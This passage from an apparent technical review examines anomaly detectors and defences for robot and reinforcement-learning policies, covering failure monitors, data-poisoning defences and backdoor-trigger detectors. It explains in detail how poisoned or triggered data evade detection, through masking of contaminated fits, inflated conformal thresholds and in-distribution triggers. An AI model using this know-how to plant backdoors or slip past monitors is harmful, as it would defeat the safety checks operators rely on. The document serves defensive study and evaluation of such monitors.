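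The same problem is clearer in the simulated box test. When the box was an unfamiliar size, the policy still closed it in 41% of runs. Agia and colleagues tried three detectors that measured only how unusual the images or 3D scans were, and all three raised false alarms in every one of those successful runs. STAC raised a false alarm in 7% of them because it monitors the policy's actions.

*EqC* (2026) points out that robots often fail in familiar settings too, for example when an object slips or something blocks the camera. It therefore labels runs only by whether the robot completed the task, as Agia does.

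Römer and colleagues try to separate the two conditions with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions have high entropy. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on data from successful runs. The imitation should be poor on anything new. Requiring both signs prevents many false alarms, but FIPER would miss a policy that is confidently wrong. Sentinel's chair test shows a similar trade-off. Requiring both of Sentinel's monitors to agree would have eliminated its one false alarm, but it would have caught only seven of the ten failures instead of all ten.

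Another approach is to ignore the parts of the scene that don't matter. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) monitors the relationships between pairs of objects, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and its target. Before deployment, a vision-language model labels which pairs matter at each stage of the task, based on successful demonstrations. While the robot works, small networks estimate the current stage and the importance of each pair, and an unusual relationship triggers an alarm only if it is important at that moment. A new object at the edge of the table should therefore have little effect. On three real tasks, balanced accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested, which is a clear improvement but still far too low for the monitor to run without supervision.

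### What the robot does after an alarm

A robot can call in a human expert when an alarm is raised, but in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) let the robot try to recover by itself. In their first test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation moved a real arm towards a door handle.

The detector stores features of 3,700 normal images from a camera on the robot's wrist. It compares each new image with the most similar stored one and raises an alarm if the distance between their features exceeds a threshold. Unlike most detectors described so far, it used labelled anomalies to set this threshold, choosing the value with the best F1 score on 692 images. On 467 new images, it caught 79 of the 96 anomalies (82.3% recall) and raised 28 false alarms on the 371 normal images (7.5%), giving a precision of 73.8%. Many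 false alarms came from images blurred by the robot's own movement. The detector also missed some collisions with the handle, which may be easier to detect by touch than from images.

After an alarm, the robot pauses for four or five seconds. If the anomaly persists, it shifts the arm by a random amount, about 2 centimetres. If that fails too, it returns to a starting position similar to ones it has succeeded from before, and tries again.

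Santhanam and colleagues then blocked the camera's view, covered the handle or started the arm with the handle out of view. The robot failed in all 20 trials without detection and recovery, but succeeded in 15 with them. In a second test, a general-purpose policy called Octo had to put a toy apple in a bowl while the experimenters covered, moved or shook the bowl. Its success rate rose from 48% to 60%, a difference of only three trials out of 25.

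Restarting accounted for 9 of the 15 successes with the door handle, and pausing and shifting the arm accounted for three each. This doesn't show that pausing is a poor strategy, because the experimenters in the bowl test removed each obstruction after five to eight seconds, and a pause of four or five seconds would usually have ended too early.

The detector's contribution is also unclear. The door policy succeeded in 64% of trials when nobody interfered, less than the 75% it achieved with interference and recovery, so the extra attempts may also have corrected ordinary mistakes. A robot that restarted at fixed intervals without a detector would have been a useful comparison, especially since asking an expert for help at random times worked surprisingly well in CoinRun.

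### Using the score to prevent failures

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, use an anomaly score to keep the robot out of trouble in the first place. They turn logpZO into a reward for staying in familiar states. If U(s′) is the score of the next state, the reward is

r = −(log U(s′) − μ)/σ + r_task,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of log U in recorded runs of the policy, and r_task is a rescaled signal for whether the robot has succeeded. Five networks learn to estimate Q(s, a) for this reward. Because Q includes later steps, it can be low for an action that looks harmless now but tends to lead to a dropped object.

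The original policy stays frozen. While it refines random numbers into an action, GUARD repeatedly nudges the result in the direction that increases Q. Each refinement step becomes

a ← a + Δ(v + λ∇Q),

where v is the policy's own correction, Δ is the step size and λ sets the strength of the nudge. For caution, GUARD lowers its estimate of Q where the five networks disagree.

In four simulated tasks with a robot hand, such as hammering a nail and opening a door, the method raised the average success rate from 60% to 96%. With random noise added to the actions, it raised the rate from 41% to 80%. The same method with only the success signal reached 66% without noise and 50% with it, so the anomaly reward accounts for most of the gain. Steering directly by an anomaly score, without estimating its future values, reached 72% without noise and 52% with it.

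Gupta and colleagues also replaced logpZO with other scores on the door task. The success rate was 95% with logpZO and 89% to 91% with an autoencoder, FIPER's random-network method or disagreement among dynamics models. It fell to 61% with a dynamics model's prediction error. Prediction error also rises during normal contact between a hand and an object, so a robot rewarded for keeping it low may learn to avoid contacts that the task requires.

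The hardware tests used a robot hand with a screwdriver. The demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and GUARD was trained entirely in simulation. Each method had 20 trials per task.

| Task | Original policy | With GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rotating the screwdriver | 20% | 60% |
| Turn it upright, palm down | 70% | 95% |
| Turn it upright, palm up | 30% | 10% |

With so few trials, only the gain in the first task is statistically significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02, 0.09 and 0.24). The experimenters did not test a version without the anomaly reward on the real hand, so the reward's contribution there is unknown.

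GUARD's poor result with the palm up may still reflect a real problem. Gupta and colleagues saw the screwdriver rotate in the real hand in a way it rarely did in simulation. They suspect the Q networks had too few examples of this movement to learn how to correct it. A monitor that only raises alarms may miss a failure or give a false alarm when it misjudges an unfamiliar state. GUARD also changes the robot's actions, so its mistakes can cause failures that the original policy would have avoided.

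## Fitting a detector on contaminated data, and using it during training

Agia and colleagues could watch their robot's calibration runs and remove the jerky ones. Nobody can check millions of recorded game frames this way, and an agent that has just started learning has no good runs to choose from. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) present MDX, a detector for use both during and after training, in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They designed one version to tolerate bad data in the reference data it is fitted on.

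### A separate distance for each action

MDX computes Mahalanobis distance on the policy network's internal features instead of the raw readings. It groups the reference states by the action the policy chooses in them. For each action a, it computes the mean μₐ and covariance Σₐ of the features in that group. When the policy chooses a in a new state, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance D² from that state's features to μₐ, computed using Σₐ.

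The sorting matters because a network tends to separate states that call for different actions, so its features form several clusters instead of one. Suppose a single feature averages −5 when the lander should do nothing and 5 when it should fire an engine, with a variance of 1 around each value. If both actions are equally common, the pooled data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An anomalous state with the value 0 would then have a pooled distance of 0, the most normal score possible, even though its squared distance from either action's cluster is 25.

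If the features for each action follow a Gaussian distribution in q dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, and a formula gives the threshold without calibration data. For a false-alarm rate of 5% on normal states, the threshold is 3.84 for one feature, 15.5 for 8 and 67.5 for 50.

However, network features are often not Gaussian, since a common type of artificial neuron outputs exactly 0 for many inputs. The formula also assumes that μₐ and Σₐ are exact, which is far from true for actions the policy rarely takes. With 50 features and 200 reference states for an action, new normal states would have an average squared distance of 67.6 instead of the theoretical 50, and nearly half of them would set off the alarm. With 10,000 reference states, the average would be 50.3.

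The conformal version of MDX avoids both problems by setting the threshold from the ranks of distances in held-out data. Those distances are inflated too, so the threshold rises with them.

Zhang and colleagues tested MDX on classic control tasks, Atari games and driving scenarios. They used three kinds of abnormal states: random noise, adversarial changes (small alterations computed to mislead the network) and states from outside the training conditions. They report that the method worked on trained agents and on agents still learning from noisy states. All three kinds are faults in single observations, though, so the criticism by Müller and colleagues applies to these tests too. MDX does not use the next state, so it would not detect altered gravity until the agent reached unusual states. It also can't recover information that the policy's features leave out, like the coin in CoinRun.

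### How contamination hides itself

Bad data in the reference can distort the estimates so much that the bad data look normal. Suppose a feature's normal values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but 10% of the reference values equal 8. These outliers would score 8 standard deviations against the normal data alone. But the fitted mean is 0.8 and the fitted standard deviation is 2.58, so they score (8 − 0.8)/2.58 = 2.79 and fall below a threshold of 3.

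Moving the outliers further away doesn't expose them. If a share c of the reference sits at distance d, the outliers' score is

(1 − c)d / √((1 − c) + c(1 − c)d²),

which approaches √((1 − c)/c) as d grows. For c = 10% this limit is exactly 3, so even outliers at 1,000 would pass. For c = 20% the limit is 2.

Outliers in the data used to fit a detector can distort the fit so much that the detector misses them, which statisticians call masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, a 2017 review, shows this with measurements of wine. An ellipse fitted to all the data stretches to include the outliers, while a robust fit reveals eight of them. In simulations with 10% contamination, *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) found that even slightly shifted outliers distorted the covariance estimate enough to cause masking.

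Masking gets worse with more features, because the chi-squared threshold rises while the largest possible squared distance for a tight cluster of outliers stays at (1 − c)/c, where c is the cluster's share of the data. With 10% contamination and 50 features, the outliers score at most 9 against a threshold of 67.5. Normal states average about 55, so the outliers look more typical than the normal data. The detector would flag about 12% of normal states and none of the outliers. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) uses the term swamping for such false alarms, which the outliers cause by distorting the fit. With 50 features and this threshold, any tight cluster that makes up more than 1.5% of the reference data is undetectable.

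Random noise is much easier to find because it spreads in every direction. If 10% of the states have ten times the normal variance in all 50 features, their average squared distance is 263 even under the contaminated fit. A detector can therefore do well on randomly corrupted states and still miss poisoned states that share a trigger, since the trigger may give them similar features.

Sorting by action can also concentrate the poison. Suppose 1% of all recorded states are poisoned, and the backdoor makes the policy choose an action that it otherwise takes in 2% of states. A third of the reference data for that action is then poisoned. If the policy otherwise takes the action in only 0.5% of states, two thirds of it is poisoned.

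### Fitting the tightest half

Medians resist contamination better than averages. In the first example, the median of the contaminated sample is 0.14. The standard deviation estimated from the median distance to that value is 1.14, so the outliers score about 6.9 and trigger the alarm.

The robust version of MDX needs an equivalent for covariance matrices. A standard choice is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (2022) explains. The statistician picks a number h, at least half the sample size, and looks for the h observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A smaller determinant means the observations spread over a smaller volume, so this selects the most compact group. The mean and covariance of that group replace the ordinary estimates, with the covariance scaled up to correct for leaving out the outer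 observations.

MCD works only if most of the data is clean, and it can fail even then. If 45% of a sample sits at exactly 3 and the rest is normal data with variance 1, the tightest half consists mostly of outliers. Its variance is about 0.15, compared with 0.64 for the tightest half made up only of normal data. An attacker who can insert many nearly identical states close to the normal ones could exploit this.

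Rare actions are a problem again, because h, the number of observations MCD keeps, must be at least about half of n + q + 1 for n observations and q features. With 50 features, MCD can discard up to 475 of 1,000 states but only 5 of 60, so if six of the 60 are poisoned, at least one will enter the fit.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still uses this remedy, fitting MCD to the features of a deep network because the reference sample may be contaminated. It also offers a cellwise version, which discards individual entries instead of whole observations. If an agent had one bad sensor, this version would keep the other readings from each step.

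### When the threshold is contaminated

Contamination can raise the threshold even when the covariance estimate is robust. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 steps, of which 100 are poisoned and have the highest scores. The conformal threshold for 5% false alarms is the 951st smallest score, which belongs to a poisoned step. Only 49 poisoned steps exceed it, so future attacks of the same kind would escape detection about half the time. With 20% contamination, three quarters would escape. If all the poisoned steps have the same score, none exceeds the threshold. With less than 5% contamination, the threshold is still a normal step's score, but a higher one than it would be with clean data. At 4%, it is near the 99th percentile of normal scores, and the detector misses weaker anomalies.

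*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves that this kind of contamination reduces detections but does not add false alarms, and describes the method as failing safe. That suits physicists, who would rather miss a new particle than announce one that doesn't exist, but for an operator watching for an attack, the missed detection is the dangerous error. The proof also assumes that the contaminating data tend to score higher than normal data. Masked outliers can score lower, which lowers the threshold and slightly increases false alarms.

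One response to contamination is to clean the calibration set, and *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes a method that does this approximately. Cutting off the highest scores is risky because, if the set was already clean, removing the top 5% before taking the 95th percentile raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 10%.

This creates a trade-off between MDX's extensions. A robust fit with the chi-squared threshold needs no calibration scores, which an attacker could contaminate, but it assumes that the features are Gaussian. The conformal threshold doesn't need that assumption, but it requires clean calibration data.

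### Why a deployment detector does not carry over to training

A detector that removed bad states before the agent learned from them would be a simple training-time defence. Suppose noise affects 10% of incoming states, and the detector removes 80% of the noisy states and 5% of the normal ones. Noisy states then make up only 2.3% of the data the agent learns from, which fits the favourable results that Zhang and colleagues report for noisy training. But this defence requires a good detector from early in training, and the agent must be able to learn without the normal states that the detector removes.

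At the start of training there is no trusted reference data, because the agent has seen few states and nobody has established which of them are clean. Robust estimation helps as long as most of the early data are clean and the bad states differ clearly from the rest.

The reference also goes out of date as the agent learns. An untrained lander tumbles and crashes, a partly trained one hovers, and a trained one descends smoothly to the pad. The later states are new because the training is working. MDX has a further problem because it measures distance between the network's features, and each update to the network changes the features of even the same state. An average computed 10,000 updates ago may no longer match the features of normal states.

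Refitting can keep up with gradual change. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) updates a geometric median and a robust covariance with every new observation, then uses them to test whether the next one is an outlier. This avoids storing a large reference set and refitting on it, but the designer must still choose how fast the estimates follow new data. With fast updates, a patient attacker can shift the estimates little by little, while with slow updates the detector flags behavior the agent has just learned as outliers.

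Rejecting new states can stop the agent from learning at all. The first time a lander touches down gently, only 50 of 10,000 states may have both legs on the ground. Those 50 contain most of what the agent needs to learn about landing, and a filter for unusual states would delete them. A robust estimator makes this more likely because it ignores small groups that differ from the majority, and it cannot distinguish an attacker's data from a discovery. Instead of filtering out new states, some training methods give the agent a bonus reward for reaching states with high novelty scores.

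An attacker may also poison data that the detector doesn't receive. For example, an attacker who changes only the reward can punish the lander for approaching the pad without changing any state. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who may replace the next state and the reward but never the current state or action, a restriction adopted for mathematical convenience. A detector that receives only current states would miss this corruption. Engineers could add the action, next state and reward to its input, but that helps only when the combination is unusual, and they would again need to know which rewards are normal.

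Finally, poisoned states can look ordinary. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) corrupts next states by adding the data's standard deviation multiplied by a random number between −r and r. For a single Gaussian feature and r = 1 (the range used in a toy maze test), a threshold that flags 5% of normal values would flag about 9% of corrupted ones. Several correlated features would make the noise easier to detect, but an attacker can choose changes that preserve the correlations. If the poisoned states have the same distribution as the clean ones, a robust fit doesn't help either. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents an attack, concludes that defences need to go beyond simple outlier detection.

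### Voting across partitions of the data

Some training-time defences limit how much any small part of the data can affect the result, without trying to identify the bad data. Most work on these defences concerns offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories without letting it act.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the dataset into 50 partitions and trains a separate policy on each. A hash function turns each trajectory into a number that determines its partition. The assignment depends on nothing else in the dataset, so adding a poisoned trajectory can't change which partitions the clean ones are in. In the basic version, the 50 policies vote on every action.

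Adding or removing K trajectories changes at most K of these policies. Each changed policy can switch its vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. The decision therefore cannot change if the lead is greater than 2K. Suppose 31 policies vote to brake, 12 to turn left and 7 to turn right. The lead is 19, so the agent still brakes after any 9 additions or removals. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different partitions, so the same lead guarantees the decision for only 4 replacements.

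This guarantee requires no clean reference and allows the attacker to change states, actions and rewards in any way. But it ensures only that the agent chooses the same action as it would have with clean data, which may still be a bad action. The operator also has to assume that the attacker changed few enough trajectories for the guarantee to hold, and Wu and colleagues warn against relying on it otherwise.

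The limit can be low. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, an attacker could reach a majority of the voting policies with 2.7% of the data, by placing one poisoned trajectory in each of 26 partitions. Each partition has only about 20 trajectories, so a single poisoned one may be enough to influence its policy.

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the guarantee by counting votes over several recent steps. This helped in the game Freeway, where the right action usually stays the same from one step to the next, but it often didn't help in Breakout or a driving task. They also searched for the lowest total reward that a given amount of poisoned data could cause. That search follows every path the poisoned agent might take, so it needs a deterministic environment and soon becomes too large.

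### Adding noise to the training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each trajectory with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. They add random noise to every update of the network, so that a few changed trajectories can alter the probability of any training outcome only slightly. If J is the average reward after clean training and b the highest possible reward, the average reward after poisoning is at least

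e^(−ε)(J − bδ),

where ε and δ describe how strongly the poison can shift those probabilities. Both grow with the number of poisoned trajectories. With J = 16.6, ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the agent keeps an average reward of at least 10.1. Unlike COPA, the method also works with continuous actions and random environments.

The next table compares the two defences for agents trained by Q-learning. The last column gives the average number of trajectories an attacker can poison without changing the agent's action at a given step.

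| Game | Training | Reward without poison | Poisoned trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No added noise | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No added noise | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |

Both defences reduce the reward by between 15% and 19%, even when nobody has attacked the data. The newer method tolerates almost six times as much poisoned data as the older one on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout. Adding more noise raised the newer method's tolerance on Breakout to 16.9 trajectories but lowered its reward to 268.4.

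Liu and colleagues also report a much larger advantage on Freeway, where their method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. The guarantees also differ, because COPA's covers the reward in one specific episode of at most 400 steps, while Liu and colleagues' covers the expected reward.

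A result for image classifiers suggests that voting could work with fewer models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how much poisoning each voter can withstand, instead of assuming that one bad example controls it completely. With this calculation, 10 partitions sometimes gave stronger guarantees than 1,000. The paper covers only attacks on labels, and a policy has no direct equivalent of a label, so the calculation would need substantial changes for reinforcement learning.

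### Learning that tolerates corrupted data

Corruption-robust methods aim for good average performance despite bad data, usually without a guarantee for any single decision. One simple tool is the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring does. With the usual cutoff at 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50, so a few extreme rewards can't dominate an update. The loss is applied to the error in the estimated value, which includes the reward, so it also limits the effect of corrupted rewards that a detector checking only states would miss.

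A learner can tolerate more corruption when its data cover the environment well. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves, for a simplified class of environments, that the loss in performance grows with the share of corrupted data divided by a measure of coverage. Part of this loss remains even with infinite data. If some important situation makes up only 1% of the dataset, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can match every clean example of it with a false one, no matter how much more data is collected in the same proportions.

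Recent experiments show progress on random corruption, but the results depend on the task. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the collected actions with random ones. Its method did best at every level when a robot arm had to move a cube. In a maze, the older method ReBRAC did better at lower levels of corruption, and the new method did better at 40%.

Xu and Chen (2025) note in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that even algorithms designed for corrupted data fail when the observations are corrupted or several kinds of corruption occur together. They suspect that training on bad data produces networks whose error rises sharply when their weights change slightly. They therefore train for weights that keep error low under small changes, which improved both algorithms they tested, under random and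 adversarial corruption. *ADG* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to restore corrupted data before training, so it works with any offline algorithm.

Good average reward doesn't rule out a backdoor. COPA's vote is more relevant because its guarantee applies to each decision, including one made while a trigger is visible. But COPA needs a fixed dataset. An agent that learns by acting chooses its own later data, so one poisoned episode can affect all the episodes after it, and the number of affected partitions is no longer limited. These defences also all change the training or its data, so they can't help someone who has only the finished policy.

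## Backdoor detectors that need clean episodes

Someone who downloads a trained policy cannot repair its training data, but may be able to run the policy where the attacker can't interfere. Several defences use episodes recorded this way as a clean reference for monitoring or filtering the policy's observations, neuron activations or action probabilities.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

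In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a user who lacks the resources to train a policy and unknowingly downloads one with a backdoor. The attacker later adds a trigger to what the policy observes, for example by putting a sticker in view of a car's camera. The sticker changes the observation but not the car's position. Bharti and colleagues collect clean data by running the suspect policy itself, and suggest test-driving the car for a few days in an enclosed facility.

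Their defence assumes that normal observations vary in some directions and hardly at all in others. It computes the covariance matrix of the clean states and finds its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue equal to the variance of the data along it. The d directions with the largest variance form the safe subspace. In deployment, the defence replaces every observation with the nearest point in this subspace before the policy receives it. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

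Suppose a craft has two altimeters that always agree, and x₁ and x₂ are their readings relative to the average height. All clean points then lie on the line x₁ = x₂, whose direction is u = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of an observation x is

u(uᵀx) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2),

so the defence replaces both readings with their average. The table shows what happens when the true reading is (2, 2).

| Trigger | Observation | After projection |
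|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (3, −3) | (5, −1) | (2, 2) |
| (3, 0) | (5, 2) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The projection completely removes the trigger (3, −3) because that trigger is perpendicular to the line. It can't remove (3, 3), which lies along the line and so looks just like a craft flying higher.

Bharti and colleagues assume that every trigger is perpendicular to the safe subspace. They also assume that the policy is optimal on all states that occur in normal operation, and that a change in the observation changes the action probabilities by at most L times as much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, then with high probability

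V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

Here V* is the best possible value without triggers, V is the value of the protected policy under attack, D is the number of input dimensions and the λs are the variances of the discarded directions. The first term accounts for the real information lost with those directions. The second, ε, comes from estimating the subspace with limited data. Bharti and colleagues show that the number of clean samples needed grows as D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

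This guarantee is hard to use in practice. A policy's value is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is less than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the discarded directions must have a combined standard deviation below 0.01. For the video game Breakout, where D is 28,224, setting ε to a tenth of the maximum value makes D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) about 28 billion, and the full sample-size formula has further factors. The experiments needed only tens of thousands of samples, so they are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

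Those experiments used easy triggers. In Boxing, where the policy observes 32 bytes of the game's memory, the trigger changed an unused byte from 0 to 255. In Breakout, it was a 6 × 6 pixel square in the top left of the arena. Both triggers changed parts of the input that never vary in normal play. With enough clean data, the projection fully restored the agents' performance. An alarm on the unused byte would also have detected the Boxing trigger.

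### Triggers partly inside the safe subspace

In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) applied the projection to programs that control mobile phone networks. The state contains 160 numbers (eight measurements, such as signal strength and download speed, at each of 20 steps), and the safe subspace has 20 dimensions. They suggest recording the clean data in a controlled test cell before live use.

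They first removed the part of each trigger that lay inside the safe subspace. The projection then restored all the lost return for four different backdoor attacks, as expected from the algebra. They also tested the original triggers, which make the network's measurements look worse. If a share η of a trigger's length is perpendicular to the subspace, a share √(1 − η²) remains after projection. The third column applies this formula to the values of η that Uddin and colleagues measured.

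| Attack | Share outside, η | Share left | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

Uddin and colleagues conclude that η alone predicts recovery. Their evidence is weak because it covers only four attacks, and recovery presumably also depends on how strongly a policy reacts to what remains of the trigger. They also tested an alarm based on the distance between an observation and its projection. The alarm's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.62 on the three attacks that the projection failed to stop.

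An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each observation, did much better. It learned only from clean observations and recovered 95% to 100% of the lost return on all four attacks. It may have done better because clean data fill only part of the safe subspace. If the craft with two altimeters never flies more than 3 above its average height, an autoencoder can learn that (5, 5) is abnormal, but a projection cannot.

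The projection can also fail if its reference contains triggers. When 10% of the reference was contaminated, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. A fixed trigger of length t in a share c of the data adds a variance of c(1 − c)t² in its own direction, or 2.25 when c = 10% and t = 5. If the added variance exceeds that of the weakest direction in the safe subspace, the trigger's direction replaces that one, and the defence preserves the trigger instead of removing it. This is related to the masking that contamination causes in Mahalanobis distance. Contamination wasn't always harmful, however. The projection still removed all the triggers that Uddin and colleagues had confined to the perpendicular directions, and recovery from Q-Incept rose from zero to 33%.

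### Triggers that look normal

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built triggers to break the assumption behind the projection. These triggers, which they call in-distribution triggers, look like something the environment could show but almost never occur naturally. In Breakout, they used a missing wall tile that looks plausible but is practically impossible under the game's mechanics.

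The projection failed to remove this trigger, regardless of how many clean samples or dimensions Vyas and colleagues used. Tiles often disappear in normal play, so the safe subspace includes the directions in which their pixels change. A projection also can't remove a combination of changes that are individually normal. If tiles A and B each disappear in some clean episodes but never together, the subspace still contains both directions, so the projection doesn't change an image with both tiles missing.

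Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for the trigger's effect inside the policy network. They used a grid world where the agent must find a gap in a river of lava. Three extra squares of lava appear in varying places, and the trigger is a cross that forms when they line up with the river. The backdoored agent walks into the lava when it sees the cross. When no cross appeared, the backdoored agent and an agent with no backdoor both succeeded in about 95% of episodes.

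The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and sets a normal range for each one, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In deployment, it counts the neurons outside their ranges and flags the episode if the count exceeds a limit. With these percentiles, each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time in normal operation, so on average about 2.6 of the 64 are outside. The limit has to be well above this average because neurons tend to leave their ranges together.

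The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms on 3% of those without, for an F1 score of 0.94. Vyas and colleagues chose this version from nine pairs of percentiles and 80 limits by testing them on episodes that contained the trigger. A user with only clean episodes couldn't do this but could set the limit to allow 3% false alarms. The choice of percentiles probably matters little, because most of the nine pairs had an AUC above 0.95. The highest AUC was 0.98 according to the results section, though the introduction gives 0.96.

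How the detector counts neurons is less clear. Vyas and colleagues justify limits of up to 80 by noting that the network has 256 neurons, but if the detector reads only 64, the count at a single step could never exceed a limit of 64 or more. They also classify whole episodes and do not report the detection delay. They suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, but the agent may already have entered the lava by then.

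The test covered one trigger and one backdoored agent. Vyas and colleagues don't report whether the detector also raises an alarm when an agent without a backdoor sees the cross. If it does, the detector may be reacting to an unusual scene rather than to the backdoor. Such an alarm would still help stop an attack, but it wouldn't show that the policy has a backdoor.

A user needs access to the network's neurons to run this detector, which a vendor may not allow. The user also can't be sure the reference is free of triggers, because the lava might form a cross by chance. The percentile ranges offer some protection, since a trigger present in fewer than 2% of the recorded steps couldn't push the 98th percentile above every normal value.

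### BehaviorGuard and the policy's action probabilities

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look only at the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions. From clean runs, they compute the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability of each action k. If p_{t,k} is the probability of that action at step t, the behavioural drift score is

BDSₜ = ½ Σₖ ((p_{t,k} − μₖ)/(σₖ + ε))²,

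where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table works through two steps of an invented policy for Breakout, one normal and one with a trigger that makes the paddle stop.

| Action | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Normal step | Triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Stay | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
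| **Drift score** | | | **0.28** | **31.6** |

In the triggered step, the probability of staying is 7.5 standard deviations above its mean, which alone contributes 28.1 to the score. On the clean data, the average score is half the number of actions, or 1.5 here.

BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift score with a tail statistic, the share of steps with rare scores. It estimates how common each score is by smoothing the observed scores into a density curve. A score counts as rare if its density is below the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs. BehaviorGuard then expresses both numbers as standard deviations from their averages in clean runs, adds them and divides by √2. BehaviorGuard flags the policy as possibly backdoored if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

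Suppose the trigger is present in 5% of the steps of a run. The average drift score is about 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 31.6 = 3.0. If clean runs average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 3 standard deviations above the clean average. If all the triggered steps are rare, the tail statistic is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 ≈ 0.098. If clean runs average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, this is 1.6 standard deviations above the clean average. The combined score is (3.0 + 1.6)/√2 ≈ 3.3, which would raise an alarm if the 95th percentile for clean runs were, say, 1.8.

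The published algorithm estimates the density curve from the run it is testing, so if the trigger is present for most of the run, the triggered scores are common and may not count towards the tail statistic.

The drift score also doesn't depend on the state, which is a problem for very confident policies. Suppose a policy always gives one of three actions a probability of 1 and chooses each equally often. Over clean episodes, each action's probability then has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so the drift score is 1.5 whichever action the policy picks, even if a trigger makes it pick the wrong one.

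#### Correcting actions during the run

BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent runs. If the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces each further action with 50% probability for as long as the score stays above that threshold. The replacement is the most common action at the same timestep in the clean runs, regardless of the current state.

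The AUC for detection was above 0.90 on all four Atari games. The next table gives the average returns.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

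These results are surprisingly good. In three of the games, the agent scored higher with a trigger and BehaviorGuard than with neither. The 72-point gap in Breakout is far too large to be chance over 1,000 episodes. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to "regularization effects", but it is hard to see how the correction could produce them. The correction waits five steps, leaves about half the actions uncorrected and ignores where the ball is. A fixed sequence of actions can score well if the game unfolds almost the same way every time, so playing the reference actions alone would have been a useful control.

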